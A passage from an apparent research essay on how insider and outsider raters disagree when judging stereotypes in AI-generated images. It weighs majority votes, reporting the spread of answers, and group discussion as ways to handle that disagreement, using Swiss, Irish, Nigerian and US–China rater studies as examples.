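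The reason the Swiss didn't mind is less clear. It may be that their own country created the cliché, or that the cliché is flattering. They also felt that Switzerland had more control over how others see it, and viewers from a rich country may have less to fear from a silly picture. All four conditions hold for Switzerland and none holds for the thatched huts in Kampala, so comparing the two cases can't show which conditions mattered.

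The Irish group offers a little evidence on whether the origin of a cliché matters. The Irish drinking cliché is partly home-made, since an Irish brewer has spent heavily on making Guinness famous, yet one Irish judge complained that "everybody must think the Irish absolutely do nothing but drink". This suggests that people don't necessarily welcome a cliché because their own country helped create it. But this cliché is also less flattering than a clean Alpine village. A better test would show Ugandans two sets of flattering pictures, one based on Uganda's own tourist advertising and one on foreign travel magazines. If they objected only to the second set, the cliché's origin would matter apart from how flattering it was.

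### Insiders and outsiders looking at the same pictures

The South Asian participants thought that outsiders would accept stereotyped pictures as accurate, but nobody in those studies asked any outsiders. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) did so in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*. They used 6,600 images of six everyday things, such as cars, cooking pots and shopfronts, including both real photographs and pictures from two image generators. For each image, one person in Africa, one in Europe and one in Southeast Asia chose the regions where such an object, or such a background, might be found.

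People from a region were more likely than outsiders to recognise the object and background in real photographs as typical of it. They often accepted ordinary things, such as a bag with no regional pattern. Results for generated pictures were more mixed, and outsiders were often more likely than locals to accept the stereotyped ones. Outsiders accepted rural scenes and rudimentary infrastructure as representative of Africa and Southeast Asia, but people from those regions did not. Residents of Europe were also less convinced than outsiders that meat-and-potato dinners represented their region.

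This is good evidence for what the South Asian participants suspected, but Hall and colleagues illustrate the reversal with examples and don't say how often it happened. They also treat Africa as one region, so a judge in Nairobi counts as an insider for a picture of Senegal. And they asked whether pictures were representative rather than whether they were insulting.

Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied evaluation more directly in *Jury Duty*. They showed five American and five mainland Chinese raters 626 generated pictures of food, clothing and buildings. Half the pictures had American subjects and half had Chinese ones, and each came with a question of taste or appropriateness. Many Americans, for example, associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China see it as fresh and reliable.

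The Americans largely agreed with one another (alpha = 0.86), as did the Chinese (alpha = 0.74). The two groups' average ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12, though both groups agreed on which country a picture belonged to. In Barthes's terms, the pictures had the same denotation for both groups but different connotations.

The researchers chose many of the items to divide Americans and Chinese, so the low correlation does not show how often the two groups disagree in general. The high alphas show that people can agree on what a picture suggests, which the scores from the eight-country study might lead one to doubt. However, all ten raters were between 24 and 30, and the researchers found them through university-linked social media groups. Neither study separates people who live in a country from those who have left it, so the Irish and Nigerian contrasts remain untested.

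### What the disagreement means for the three views

Disagreement among insiders is least troubling for the view that a depiction is fair when it matches the facts, because that view doesn't depend on their opinions. If two Ugandans disagree about how common thatched huts are in Kampala, someone can check. But the view doesn't help resolve a dispute like the Nigerian one, in which nobody claimed that the picture was inaccurate.

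Low agreement is a bigger problem for the view that accurate details can express a stereotype, because that view relies on associations that enough people share to make them predictable. An alpha of 0.09 is a poor basis for saying that "Ugandans" read a picture in a certain way. But the judges' yes-or-no question combined what foreigners would conclude from a picture with whether the judge minded. A 57-year-old South Korean may know what foreigners would conclude and not care. Researchers could separate the two by asking "What would a foreigner think of your country after seeing this?" and then "Does that bother you?" People might agree much more on the first question than on the second. If the worry is about what foreigners come to believe, foreigners' own answers matter more than the judges' answers to either question.

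Some people think that removing the cues also misrepresents the group, and for them this disagreement is another reason for caution. Withdrawing the Nigerian picture because the woman objected would remove one that the two men liked, but keeping it would mean ignoring the only judge who lives in Nigeria. Participants in the Pakistani workshop disagreed in much the same way about "clean" pictures, and a larger group would probably not have settled the argument.

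### Votes, spreads and discussions

The simplest way to handle disagreement is a majority vote, which gives a developer one answer per picture. It works best when the judges are answering a factual question and make their mistakes independently, but even then the majority can overrule the only judge who knows the answer. In the Swiss group, two French speakers rated a picture of "a person in Switzerland" 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the only German speaker gave it 1 because they recognized the man's lederhosen as Bavarian.

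On matters of feeling, majority votes hide minority views, and larger panels hide them more reliably. Suppose that 30 per cent of Pakistanis find a certain picture demeaning. A majority of three randomly chosen judges would call it demeaning about 22 per cent of the time. A majority of 101 judges would almost never do so, even though tens of millions of people found it demeaning. Hall and colleagues advise against majority votes for a similar reason. With one judge from each of three regions, two outsiders could always outvote the insider.

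A second option is to report the spread of answers. Artstein, in a chapter on agreement between annotators, warns that a single agreement score can hide where the variation comes from, and says researchers should use such scores to explore patterns in their data. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each group of raters. Reporting the spread shows minority views, but it doesn't settle what the developer should do, and it treats the Swiss judge's knowledge of lederhosen the same as somebody's dislike of a colour.

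Measuring the spread of opinion within a group also takes more judges than most of these studies had. If one of three randomly chosen judges finds a picture demeaning, the share of the whole group who would agree could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. The judges in the eight-country study were not randomly chosen, which adds to the uncertainty.

Discussion brings out the reasons behind people's ratings, which votes and the spread of scores cannot. The Irish judges laughed at pictures of families and gave them fairly positive emotional ratings. They revealed only in discussion that the drinks in so many of the pictures felt like an accumulation of small insults. But discussion is slow, its results are hard to compare between groups, and a confident speaker can persuade the others. Qadri and colleagues favour discussion, but had participants comment alone first to limit that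 influence. Discussion can also come before scoring, as it did for Johnson and colleagues' rubrics. This makes the later scores more consistent but risks leaving out features on which the community is divided.

Replacing human raters with AI models does not avoid the problem. Lee and colleagues had six AI models rate the same 626 pictures on a five-point scale, and the models rarely used the bottom two points. On the 213 pictures that the American raters had scored that low, the models did the same only 10 to 24 per cent of the time. Their ratings were closer to those of whichever group rated more generously, usually the Chinese raters in this set. Telling a model to answer as an American helped only partly.

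A sensible compromise would be for judges to answer alone, discuss the pictures, and then answer again, and for the researchers to publish both sets of answers. Once the German-speaking Swiss judge had explained about the lederhosen, the other two would probably have changed their scores. The two Nigerian men might still have liked the picture after listening to the woman. Comparing the two rounds would help show which disagreements come from missing information and which remain when everybody has it.
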